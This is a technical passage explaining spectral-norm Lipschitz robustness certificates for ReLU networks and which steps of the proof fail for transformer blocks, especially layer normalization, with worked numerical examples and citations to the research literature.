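# Spectral-Norm Robustness Certificates: From Feedforward ReLU Networks to Transformers

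## What a robustness certificate is and what a transformer adds

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's prediction for a given input stays the same under every change to that input smaller than a computed size. Spectral-norm certificates are among the quickest to compute because they require only an upper bound on how much the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector, and the gap between the network's two highest output scores. The proof is short for feedforward networks, where data pass through a chain of layers in a fixed order. Some steps of the proof fail for transformers, the architecture of today's large language models and many image models, which contain parts that feedforward networks lack.

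### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

Researchers became interested in certificates because of *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker has changed very slightly to make a network misclassify them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled correctly, and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The altered pictures they published look like the originals to a human, but AlexNet labels every one an ostrich. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied.

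Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten MNIST digits, people could hardly read them, yet the network's accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore look stable under random noise and still misclassify an input very close to one it classifies correctly.

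Finding such inputs also takes little computation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the network's loss responds to each pixel and then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. On a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, a step of 0.007 changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label. This step corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

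One response is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, and the error rate under their own attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the 17.9% measures only one attack, and a stronger one might cause more errors. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list a series of defences that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. If an attack fails on 60% of test images, the robust share is at most 60% and could be much lower. A certificate can only underestimate the robust share. It may miss robust inputs, but any input it certifies is safe from every attack within the stated size, including attacks not yet invented.

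As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a robustness certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that the label "dog" persists for all nearby images. The paper also distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it, and a linear classifier, for which the proof is trivial, may have certificates too small to be of much use.

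### The quantities in the certificate

Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. Cohen and colleagues note that, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of Euclidean length 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift each of a thousand pixels by 8/255.

The *spectral norm* of a matrix W, written ‖W‖₂, is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For example, the 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 triples vectors along the first axis and halves vectors along the second, so its spectral norm is 3.

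The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The function f(x) = 3x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3. A linear layer Wx + b has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖₂, because the bias b drops out of the difference. Any valid upper limit on the constant is a *Lipschitz bound*, and a function whose constant is at most 1 is *1-Lipschitz*. The common activation functions, which a network applies to each number separately, have small constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid, correcting an earlier published value of 1 for the latter.

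Some functions, such as x², have no finite Lipschitz constant L over all inputs because their slope grows without limit. Between −1 and 1, the slope of x² never exceeds 2 in size, so L = 2 works there. This is a *local* bound, which is valid only in a stated region, whereas a *global* bound holds everywhere.

The *margin* is the highest output score minus the second highest. If a network gives three classes the scores 4.1, 2.7 and 0.3, the margin is 1.4.

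The *certified radius* is a distance within which every changed input provably receives the same prediction. For a network whose scores have Lipschitz bound L, it is

r(x) = margin(x) / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 1.4, the radius is about 0.99 if L = 1 and about 0.0099 if L = 100, so the margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifier had a margin of 10.2 on the image, yet a change of length 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

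*Certified robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 550 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more. Its certified robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 55%. The true robust accuracy may be higher, since some of the other 250 correctly classified images may be robust at that radius without being certified.

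### Three families of certified methods

*Verification by relaxation* starts from a finished network and computes a lower bound on the margin over all inputs within the chosen distance. If the bound is positive, no input within that distance can change the prediction. Computing the exact minimum is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so practical verifiers enclose each ReLU in a few linear inequalities, which gives a looser bound. The guarantee is still deterministic. According to the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), the tightest method that relaxes one neuron at a time takes several hours to several days for a single CIFAR-10 image, and its radii are typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification would give. The fastest method, which pushes an interval for each neuron through the layers, takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, but its bounds are usually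 too loose to use on networks that weren't trained for it.

*Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the class that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that this smoothed classifier keeps its prediction within the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

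where p_A is the probability of the most frequent class under noise, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee is probabilistic. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. Adversarial training of the underlying network raised this to 56% in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

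Smoothing works with any network architecture, so it can be applied to an unmodified transformer. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the transformer run by itself on a clean input.

The spectral-norm certificate belongs to the family of *Lipschitz-bounded networks*. Their designers constrain each layer so that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network has a known limit, usually 1. Certifying an input then takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division, and the guarantee is deterministic. The constraint makes training harder, because it rules out many functions that the network could otherwise learn, and training must still produce large margins. An unconstrained feedforward network also has a Lipschitz bound, but it is typically so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

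"Deterministic" describes the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and Li and colleagues cite two studies that used rounding errors to fool verifiers that were exact in theory.

### A feedforward network and a transformer block

The table describes the two architectures. The transformer column shows one *pre-normalization* block, an arrangement common in large language models. A full transformer stacks many of these blocks, then usually applies a final normalization and a linear map that produces the output scores.

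| | Feedforward ReLU network | Pre-normalization transformer block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x, a single vector | X, a matrix with n rows (one per token) and d columns |
| Normalization | none | LN(u) = γ ⊙ (u − μ)/s + β, for each row u |
| Exchange between tokens | none | head(U) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₕ) V, with Q = U W_Q, K = U W_K, V = U W_V |
| Joining the heads | none | MHA(U) = [head₁(U), …, headₚ(U)] W_O |
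| Linear maps and activation | hₖ = ReLU(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ), for k = 1, …, m − 1 | FF(U) = φ(U W_up + b_up) W_down + b_down |
| How the parts combine | h₀ = x, and F(x) = Wₘ hₘ₋₁ + bₘ | X′ = X + MHA(LN(X)), then Y = X′ + FF(LN(X′)) |

In the feedforward column, Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k, bₖ is its bias vector, and hₖ is its output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and F(x) contains one score per class. The weight matrices stay fixed after training. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it.

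A transformer's input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, each represented as a vector of d numbers. The matrix X that carries these vectors from block to block is called the *residual stream*. Each block adds the output of its attention branch to X, giving X′, and then adds the output of its feedforward branch to X′, giving Y. Adding a branch's output to its input, x + f(x), is called a *residual connection*.

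*Layer normalization* (LN) acts on each token's vector u separately. It subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation s. For example, the vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). LN then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ (the symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication) and adds a learned shift β. Software usually adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. In a pre-normalization block, LN is the first step in each branch. The original 2017 transformer applied LN after adding the branch's output to its input.

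*Self-attention* is the only part of the block that moves information between tokens. It multiplies U, the normalized matrix that enters the branch, by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce Q, K and V. Each token has one row in each of these, called its query, key and value. The product QKᵀ (ᵀ marks the transpose) contains the dot product of every query with every key. These dot products are divided by the square root of dₕ, the number of entries in each query, and the softmax function then turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the values, for instance 0.7 of one, 0.2 of another and 0.1 of a third. This whole computation is called a head, and a block has p heads, each with its own three matrices. The block joins their outputs side by side and multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O.

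The feedforward part, FF, closely resembles a small version of the network in the left-hand column. It applies two linear maps to each token separately, with an activation φ between them. The maps have weights W_up and W_down and biases b_up and b_down. In many transformers φ is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Luo and colleagues put GELU's Lipschitz constant at about 1.13.

One can measure a change to X by treating the change's n × d entries as one long vector and taking its Euclidean length. For image patches, this corresponds directly to a change in pixels. It is less natural for text, because words are discrete and a ball around one token's vector may contain no other token's vector.

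### Which steps survive?

The feedforward proof requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant that follows from its weights. It multiplies these constants to get the *product bound*, then divides the margin by that bound. The certificate is useful only if the product bound is small compared with the margin.

The linear maps and activations in a transformer block meet these conditions just as they do in a feedforward network. The other parts are harder. Layer normalization divides by a number that depends on the input. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, while the proof assumes layers applied in sequence. Self-attention multiplies the input by weights computed from that same input, and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older image architecture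 used in most of this work. The question is which steps of the feedforward proof still hold for the transformer block, and what designers would have to change in the block to recover the rest.

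## The certificate for feedforward ReLU networks, premise by premise

The proof has four steps. The first three give a Lipschitz bound L for the whole network F, and the last turns L and the margin into a certified radius. Below, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

### The proof

A linear layer turns the difference x − x′ into W(x − x′), whose length is at most ‖W‖₂ ‖x − x′‖. W stretches at least one direction by a factor of ‖W‖₂, so the spectral norm is the smallest constant for which this bound holds for all inputs. A convolution is also a linear map, and Luo and colleagues state the result for both kinds of layer.

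ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two vectors. It acts on each entry separately, so it is enough to show that it never increases the difference between two numbers a and b. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their difference unchanged. If both are negative, it maps both to zero. If a is positive and b is negative, the outputs are a and 0, which are closer together than a and b.

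Constants multiply under composition. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖.

Applying this layer by layer gives the product bound for a network with m weight matrices:

L = ‖Wₘ‖₂ · ‖Wₘ₋₁‖₂ · … · ‖W₁‖₂.

The last step concerns the scores. Suppose the network predicts class y at x, and let v = F(x′) − F(x) be the change in the scores. The lead of class y over another class j changes by v_y − v_j, which is at most √2 ‖v‖ in size. The worst case lowers the top score by some amount t and raises the runner-up by t: the lead shrinks by 2t, while v has length √2 t. Since ‖v‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, class y stays ahead of every other class as long as

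√2 · L · ‖x − x′‖ < margin(x).

Dividing by √2 · L gives the certified radius.

For example, a network with two weight matrices of spectral norms 2 and 1.5 has the product bound 3. An input with margin 1.2 then has a certified radius of 1.2 / (1.414 × 3), or about 0.283.

Researchers assembled this argument over about five years. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper Lipschitz bound for each layer of AlexNet to explain why small changes to an image could have large effects. They found that instability could arise as early as the first convolutional layer, and suggested penalizing these bounds during training. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave a guaranteed lower bound, for individual inputs, on the change needed to alter the decision. Brau and colleagues explain that the denominator of this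 bound is the largest gradient of the difference between two scores, and that a Lipschitz bound can replace it. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku and colleagues, 2018) derived a radius from the margin and the network's Lipschitz constant.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoid some of the loss in the last step by bounding the lead of class y over class j directly. They multiply the spectral norms of all layers except the last by the length of the difference between rows y and j of the last matrix. The result is at most √2 times the product bound, and often smaller.

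### Four premises

The proof relies on four premises, and later sections refer to them by number.

1. Every layer has a finite global Lipschitz constant.
2. The layer's weights are enough to determine that constant.
3. The network only composes its layers, so each layer receives the previous layer's output and nothing else.
4. The weights are fixed and known.

Premise 1 keeps the product finite. If one layer computed x², it would have no finite global Lipschitz constant, and the certified radius would be zero for every input.

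Premise 2 reduces computation because a program can calculate the spectral norms once, store their product and reuse it for every input. If a layer's constant depended on the data passing through the layer, the program would have to work out which data could reach it.

Premise 3 justifies the multiplication. Other ways of connecting layers need other rules, which may give larger bounds.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, because ordinary feedforward networks always satisfy it. The first step of the proof subtracts Wx′ from Wx and takes out the common factor W. If the matrix itself depended on the input, the difference would be

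W(x)x − W(x′)x′ = W(x)(x − x′) + (W(x) − W(x′))x′.

The second term grows with the length of x′, so bounding the size of W is no longer enough. We also need to know how fast W changes and how long x′ can be.

### How loose the product bound can be

The product bound assumes that every layer applies its maximum stretch to the same change. In practice, the direction that one layer stretches most may be a direction that the next layer shrinks. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases, whose weight matrices are

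W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1.5).

The two weight matrices have spectral norms 2 and 1.5, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 3. The first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 1.5. The network's scores are therefore 0.2·ReLU(x₁) and 0.15·ReLU(x₂). Its true Lipschitz constant is 0.2, so the product bound is 15 times too large.

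This reduces the certified radius by the same factor. At the input (4, 1), the scores are 0.8 and 0.15, a margin of 0.65. The nearest point where the two scores are equal is (1.92, 2.56), which is 2.6 away.

| Method | Certified radius at (4, 1) |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 0.15 |
| Product bound with the row difference of Tobler and colleagues | 0.22 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 2.30 |
| Actual distance to the decision boundary | 2.60 |

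The gap can be arbitrarily large. If we replace both entries of 0.1 with 0.001, the product bound is still 3, but the true constant falls to 0.002. Depth also weakens the certificate. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 have a product bound of 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Virmaux and Scaman showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues cite this result in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) when they describe the product bound as arbitrarily loose. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in general, so practical methods look for an upper bound between the true constant and the product.

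Virmaux and Scaman's own method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Within a piece, each hidden neuron is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. The network therefore acts as the matrix

Wₘ Dₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ … D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The largest spectral norm over all on–off patterns is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It may still be too large, because no input may produce the worst pattern. In the two-layer example there are only four patterns, and the largest norm among them is the true constant, 0.2.

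The number of patterns doubles with every neuron. Virmaux and Scaman reduce the search by splitting the product into pairs of neighbouring matrices, maximizing over one hidden layer at a time and multiplying the results. A single layer of 128 neurons still has about 3 × 10³⁸ patterns, so for layers of realistic width they use a greedy search. This search can miss the worst pattern, in which case the result may be too small. The result is therefore a useful estimate of the Lipschitz constant but can't be used for a certificate.

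LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), keeps the guarantee. It replaces the on–off patterns with an inequality that every ReLU satisfies. If a neuron's input changes by p, its output changes by some q that has the same sign as p (or is zero) and is no larger in size, so q(p − q) ≥ 0. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest number ρ, together with a diagonal matrix T of nonnegative weights, such that

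‖W₂c‖² ≤ ρ ‖a‖² − 2 cᵀT(W₁a − c)

holds for all vectors a and c. When a is a real change in the input and c is the resulting change in the hidden layer, the ReLU inequality ensures that the subtracted term is never negative. It follows that ‖W₂c‖² ≤ ρ ‖a‖², and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound.

Finding ρ and T means solving a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimization problem for which reliable solvers exist. Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖W₂‖₂² recovers the product bound, so the best T gives a bound at least as tight. In the two-layer example, T = diag(0.01, 2.25) gives ρ = 0.04, so the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, which equals the true constant.

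The program's matrix has a row for every input coordinate and every hidden neuron, and the running time of standard solvers grows at least with the cube of the number of rows. Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version that takes less computation because it uses one weight per layer instead of one per neuron, but it gives a looser bound. One can also split a deep network into blocks, bound each block and multiply the bounds, but this ignores any cancellation between blocks. The product bound, by comparison, requires one spectral norm per matrix and works for networks of any size.

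A tighter bound also doesn't make the network itself more robust. Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training does nothing to push the decision boundary away from the inputs, so even the exact Lipschitz constant may give small certified radii.

### Changes to the weights

The same product limits how much the scores change when the weights change and the input stays fixed. This matters if, for instance, someone rounds the weights to save memory. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove the bound for ReLU networks without biases. Let B be the greatest allowed length of an input, and add a matrix Uₖ to each weight matrix Wₖ, where ‖Uₖ‖₂ is at most ‖Wₖ‖₂/m. The scores then move by at most

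e · B · (‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖Wₘ‖₂) · (‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖Uₘ‖₂/‖Wₘ‖₂),

where e is about 2.718.

To see why, follow the error through one layer. Let h be the original input to the layer and h′ the input after the earlier weights have changed. The layer's output changes by

(W + U)h′ − Wh = (W + U)(h′ − h) + Uh.

The first term is at most the existing error times (1 + 1/m)‖W‖₂. The second is new error, which depends on the length of h. Over m layers, the factors of 1 + 1/m multiply to at most e, and the new errors add up to the sum in the bound.

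This argument uses two properties of ReLU. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so it doesn't enlarge the error between layers. It also maps zero to zero, so the length of h is at most B times the product of the earlier norms. The certificate for input changes requires only the first property because it doesn't use the length of h.

Suppose the earlier network with norms 2 and 1.5 has no biases and its inputs have length at most 1. If rounding changes each matrix by 1% in spectral norm, the scores move by at most 2.718 × 3 × 0.02, or about 0.16. The lead of the top class then shrinks by at most 0.23, so an input with margin 1.2 keeps its label. By the same calculation, the label stays the same for any change of up to about 5% in each matrix.

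### The same product in generalization bounds

The ratio of the product bound to the margin also appears in theorems about *generalization*, which limit a network's overall error rate on new inputs drawn from the same source as its training data. These theorems don't cover inputs that an attacker has altered.

Neyshabur and colleagues obtain such a theorem from their bound on weight changes. They add random noise to the weights, small enough that the scores usually move by less than a quarter of a chosen margin γ. The existing PAC-Bayes framework then bounds the network's error on new data in terms of the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less and a term that grows with the product of the spectral norms divided by γ.

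This proof also uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Halving one weight matrix and doubling the next therefore leaves the output of a network without biases unchanged, so Neyshabur and colleagues can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm. Smooth activations such as GELU lack this scaling property.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a similar theorem with a different proof. It allows any activations that map zero to zero and have known Lipschitz constants. Their bound contains the product of the spectral norms, divided by the margin and multiplied by a correction that measures how far each weight matrix is from a reference matrix chosen in advance.

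They also measured these quantities while training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for correct and random labels, but after normalization the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, so, as with robustness, we can learn little from the margin without normalizing it.

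Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that their generalization bound and the original version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound are both much looser than one that other researchers computed numerically. The product of spectral norms still appears in later theory. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the worst-class error of randomized smoothing, and its bound includes the product of the underlying ReLU network's squared spectral norms.

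*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) attempts to extend this theory to transformers, but it had to simplify the architecture. Its model has one attention head per block and no residual connections. In place of layer normalization, the model shortens any token vector longer than 1 to length 1, a 1-Lipschitz operation that keeps the inputs to every attention head bounded. Earlier transformer bounds contain a factor that can grow exponentially with depth, and Sakai and Imaizumi reduce or remove it by using all the singular values of each trained matrix. They expect their bounds to be numerically vacuous at practical sizes, meaning that the bounds would permit any error rate. Although the goal is a weaker guarantee than a certificate, the theory doesn't yet cover the standard transformer block.

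### What norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent

Designers can avoid a large product by forcing every spectral norm to be at most 1, but a ReLU network then loses the ability to represent some very simple functions. Huster and colleagues, in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), use the absolute value |x| as an example. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The usual way to build it from ReLUs is

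|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

With one hidden layer, no other choice of weights gives a smaller product of norms. The neurons active for large positive x must together produce a slope of 1, and those active for large negative x must produce a slope of −1. These two groups of neurons are separate, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two layers' norms is at least 2.

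Adding layers can't bring the product down to 1. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) shows this for networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, increasing and applied entry by entry. If such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but isn't linear, so no such network can represent it. ReLU networks fail here because ReLU discards part of the signal whenever a neuron is off, and the constrained weights can't amplify what remains.

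They replace ReLU with MaxMin, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. MaxMin only reorders the entries, so it preserves the vector's norm. With first-layer weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, MaxMin outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a second layer with the same weights turns these into |x|. Both spectral norms are now 1, and the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. The limit therefore comes from combining ReLU with norm constraints, and the certificate works equally well with MaxMin.

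### From the proof to a working program

Rounding errors or bugs can cause a program to compute incorrect certificates. Tobler and colleagues examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues, which applies the theorem above, and found that it could certify predictions that were not robust.

Rounding alone caused one fault. Tobler and colleagues built a tiny network with two weights of opposite sign and magnitude about 10⁻³⁸, which predicts one class for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. The certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz bound to zero. A bound of zero implies that changing the input never changes the output, so the certifier certified every output at every radius.

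Another fault, a programming error, affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves a ReLU network's predictions essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

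Programs usually compute spectral norms by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. The estimates approach the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. For diag(3, 0.5), starting from the vector (1, 1), the first two estimates are 2.15 and 2.999, while the spectral norm is 3.

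Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. It then replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, computes the Frobenius norm again, and takes the square root of the result to undo the squaring. For diag(3, 0.5), this gives 3.041 and then 3.001. Stopping early loosens the bound somewhat, but the certificate stays valid.

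The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and tracks the error whenever it rounds a number. This makes its certificates only slightly looser. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

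On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the bounds took 19 hours to compute, and the certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% as the best unverified result at that radius, from a more advanced architecture. They suggest that plain ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and certifiably robust on this dataset.

The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, although Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add. Its specification also treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes its scores in floating point. The verified proof therefore covers the certifier's arithmetic but not rounding errors in the network it certifies.

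## Layer normalization: a constant set by the input's spread, not by the weights

In layer normalization, subtracting the mean never increases a distance, but dividing by the standard deviation can, because the standard deviation may be very close to zero. This division violates the first two premises of the feedforward proof. Without the small constant ε, the layer has no finite global Lipschitz constant, and how much it stretches a change depends on the token as well as on the weights. With ε, the layer has a global bound, but it is very large.

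### The Jacobian

The *Jacobian* of a function at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives there. The Jacobian's spectral norm is the largest factor by which the function stretches very small changes to the input at that point. A linear layer has the same Jacobian, W, at every point, but the Jacobian of layer normalization changes from token to token.

Let u be a token's vector with d entries, and let z = u − μ be the same vector after centring. If σ is the standard deviation of the entries, then ‖z‖ = √d · σ. The layer's output is γ ⊙ z/s + β, where s = √(σ² + ε). A small change in u affects the output in two ways, because it moves z and it also changes s. The quotient rule gives

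J = diag(γ) · (1/s) · (M − zzᵀ/(d s²)),

where M is the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. M accounts for the movement of z, and the term with zzᵀ accounts for the change in s.

With every entry of γ equal to 1, the effect of J depends on the direction of the change:

- Adding the same number to every entry has no effect, because centring removes it.
- A change along z, which makes the token's pattern larger or smaller without altering its shape, shrinks or grows by the factor ε/s³. This factor is zero if ε is zero.
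- Any change at right angles to both of these directions grows or shrinks by the factor 1/s.

Since ε is at most s², ε/s³ is at most 1/s, so the spectral norm of J is exactly 1/s for tokens with three or more entries. For other values of γ, the norm is at most g/s, where g is the largest absolute value in γ. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the same bound, g/√(σ² + ε), in a table of network components.

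If ε is zero, the norm is 1/σ, which grows without limit as the token's entries approach each other. For example, the token (1.001, 1, 0.999) has a standard deviation of about 0.0008, and layer normalization stretches a small change along (1, −2, 1) by a factor of about 1,225. For any constant L, some token has a standard deviation below 1/L, so no global bound exists and premise 1 fails.

Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, doesn't have this problem. After training, it divides each channel by a stored standard deviation that doesn't depend on the input, so it is a fixed linear map. A program can compute its Lipschitz constant from the stored numbers.

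### Two nearly identical tokens

The failure is easiest to see with two entries per token. Let γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0, and compare the tokens (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001). Each has a standard deviation of 0.0005. Layer normalization maps the first to (1, −1) and the second to (−1, 1).

The tokens are about 0.0014 apart and their outputs are about 2.83 apart, so the layer stretches the difference by a factor of 2,000. Bringing the tokens ten times closer, to (1.0001, 1) and (1, 1.0001), leaves the outputs unchanged and raises the factor to 20,000.

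With two entries, the layer's output depends only on which entry is larger. It is (1, −1) when u₁ > u₂ and (−1, 1) when u₁ < u₂, with a jump at the line u₁ = u₂. The Jacobian is zero everywhere else, so measuring it at any number of sample tokens would show no sensitivity. Luo and colleagues state that the largest gradient equals the Lipschitz constant when the function's domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The rule doesn't apply here because the function is undefined where u₁ = u₂, so its domain isn't convex.

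### The stabilizing constant and depth

Adding ε removes the jump. The divisor s can no longer fall below √ε, so the Jacobian norm is at most g/√ε everywhere, and layer normalization has the global Lipschitz bound

L = g/√ε.

For γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the bound is about 316. The same two tokens now have s ≈ 0.0032 and outputs of about (0.156, −0.156) and (−0.156, 0.156), so the layer stretches their difference by a factor of about 312. The bound is nearly exact for this pair. Reducing ε to 0.000001 raises the bound to 1,000.

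Premise 1 now holds, and so does premise 2, since the bound depends only on γ and ε. But the bound is still far too large for a useful certificate. With one layer whose bound is 316, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.022, even if the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 normalizations inside its branches. If we ignore the residual connections and treat everything else as 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰, and the certified radius for the same margin is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

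A more careful calculation of the global constant may not help. The product bound was loose in the feedforward examples because successive layers stretched different directions, but it is exact for two normalizations in a row, both with γ = 1 and β = 0. If all entries of a token are equal, the first layer outputs the zero vector, whose entries are also equal, so both layers stretch small changes by the full factor of 316. The true Lipschitz constant of the pair is therefore 1/ε, or 100,000.

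By contrast, a token with a standard deviation of 1 comes out of the first layer with almost the same spread, and each layer stretches small changes by a factor of at most about 1. The global bound is huge because it has to cover tokens with almost no spread, even if the network never produces them.

### Rescaled weights, unchanged outputs

Suppose a linear layer without a bias feeds directly into a normalization, so that u = Wh. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies both z and σ by 10, and the two factors cancel if ε is zero. For instance, the normalization maps both (1, 3) and (10, 30) to (−1, 1). The spectral norm of W is ten times larger, but the two layers together compute the same function.

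The same cancellation occurs in the Jacobian. Multiplying W by ten makes it stretch a change ten times more, but the normalization, through its factor of 1/σ, then stretches that change ten times less. We therefore can't infer anything about the combined map from the norm of W unless we also know the spread of the tokens that W produces. Keeping ‖W‖₂ at or below 1 has no effect just before a normalization, because we can scale any matrix down to meet this constraint without changing the output.

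The same freedom exists in a whole pre-normalization transformer. Suppose we multiply the token vectors that enter the first block by 0.01, along with every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream (W_O, W_down and b_down in each block). The residual stream then shrinks by a factor of 100 throughout. If ε is zero, each normalization removes this factor, including the final one before the output scores, so the scores stay the same.

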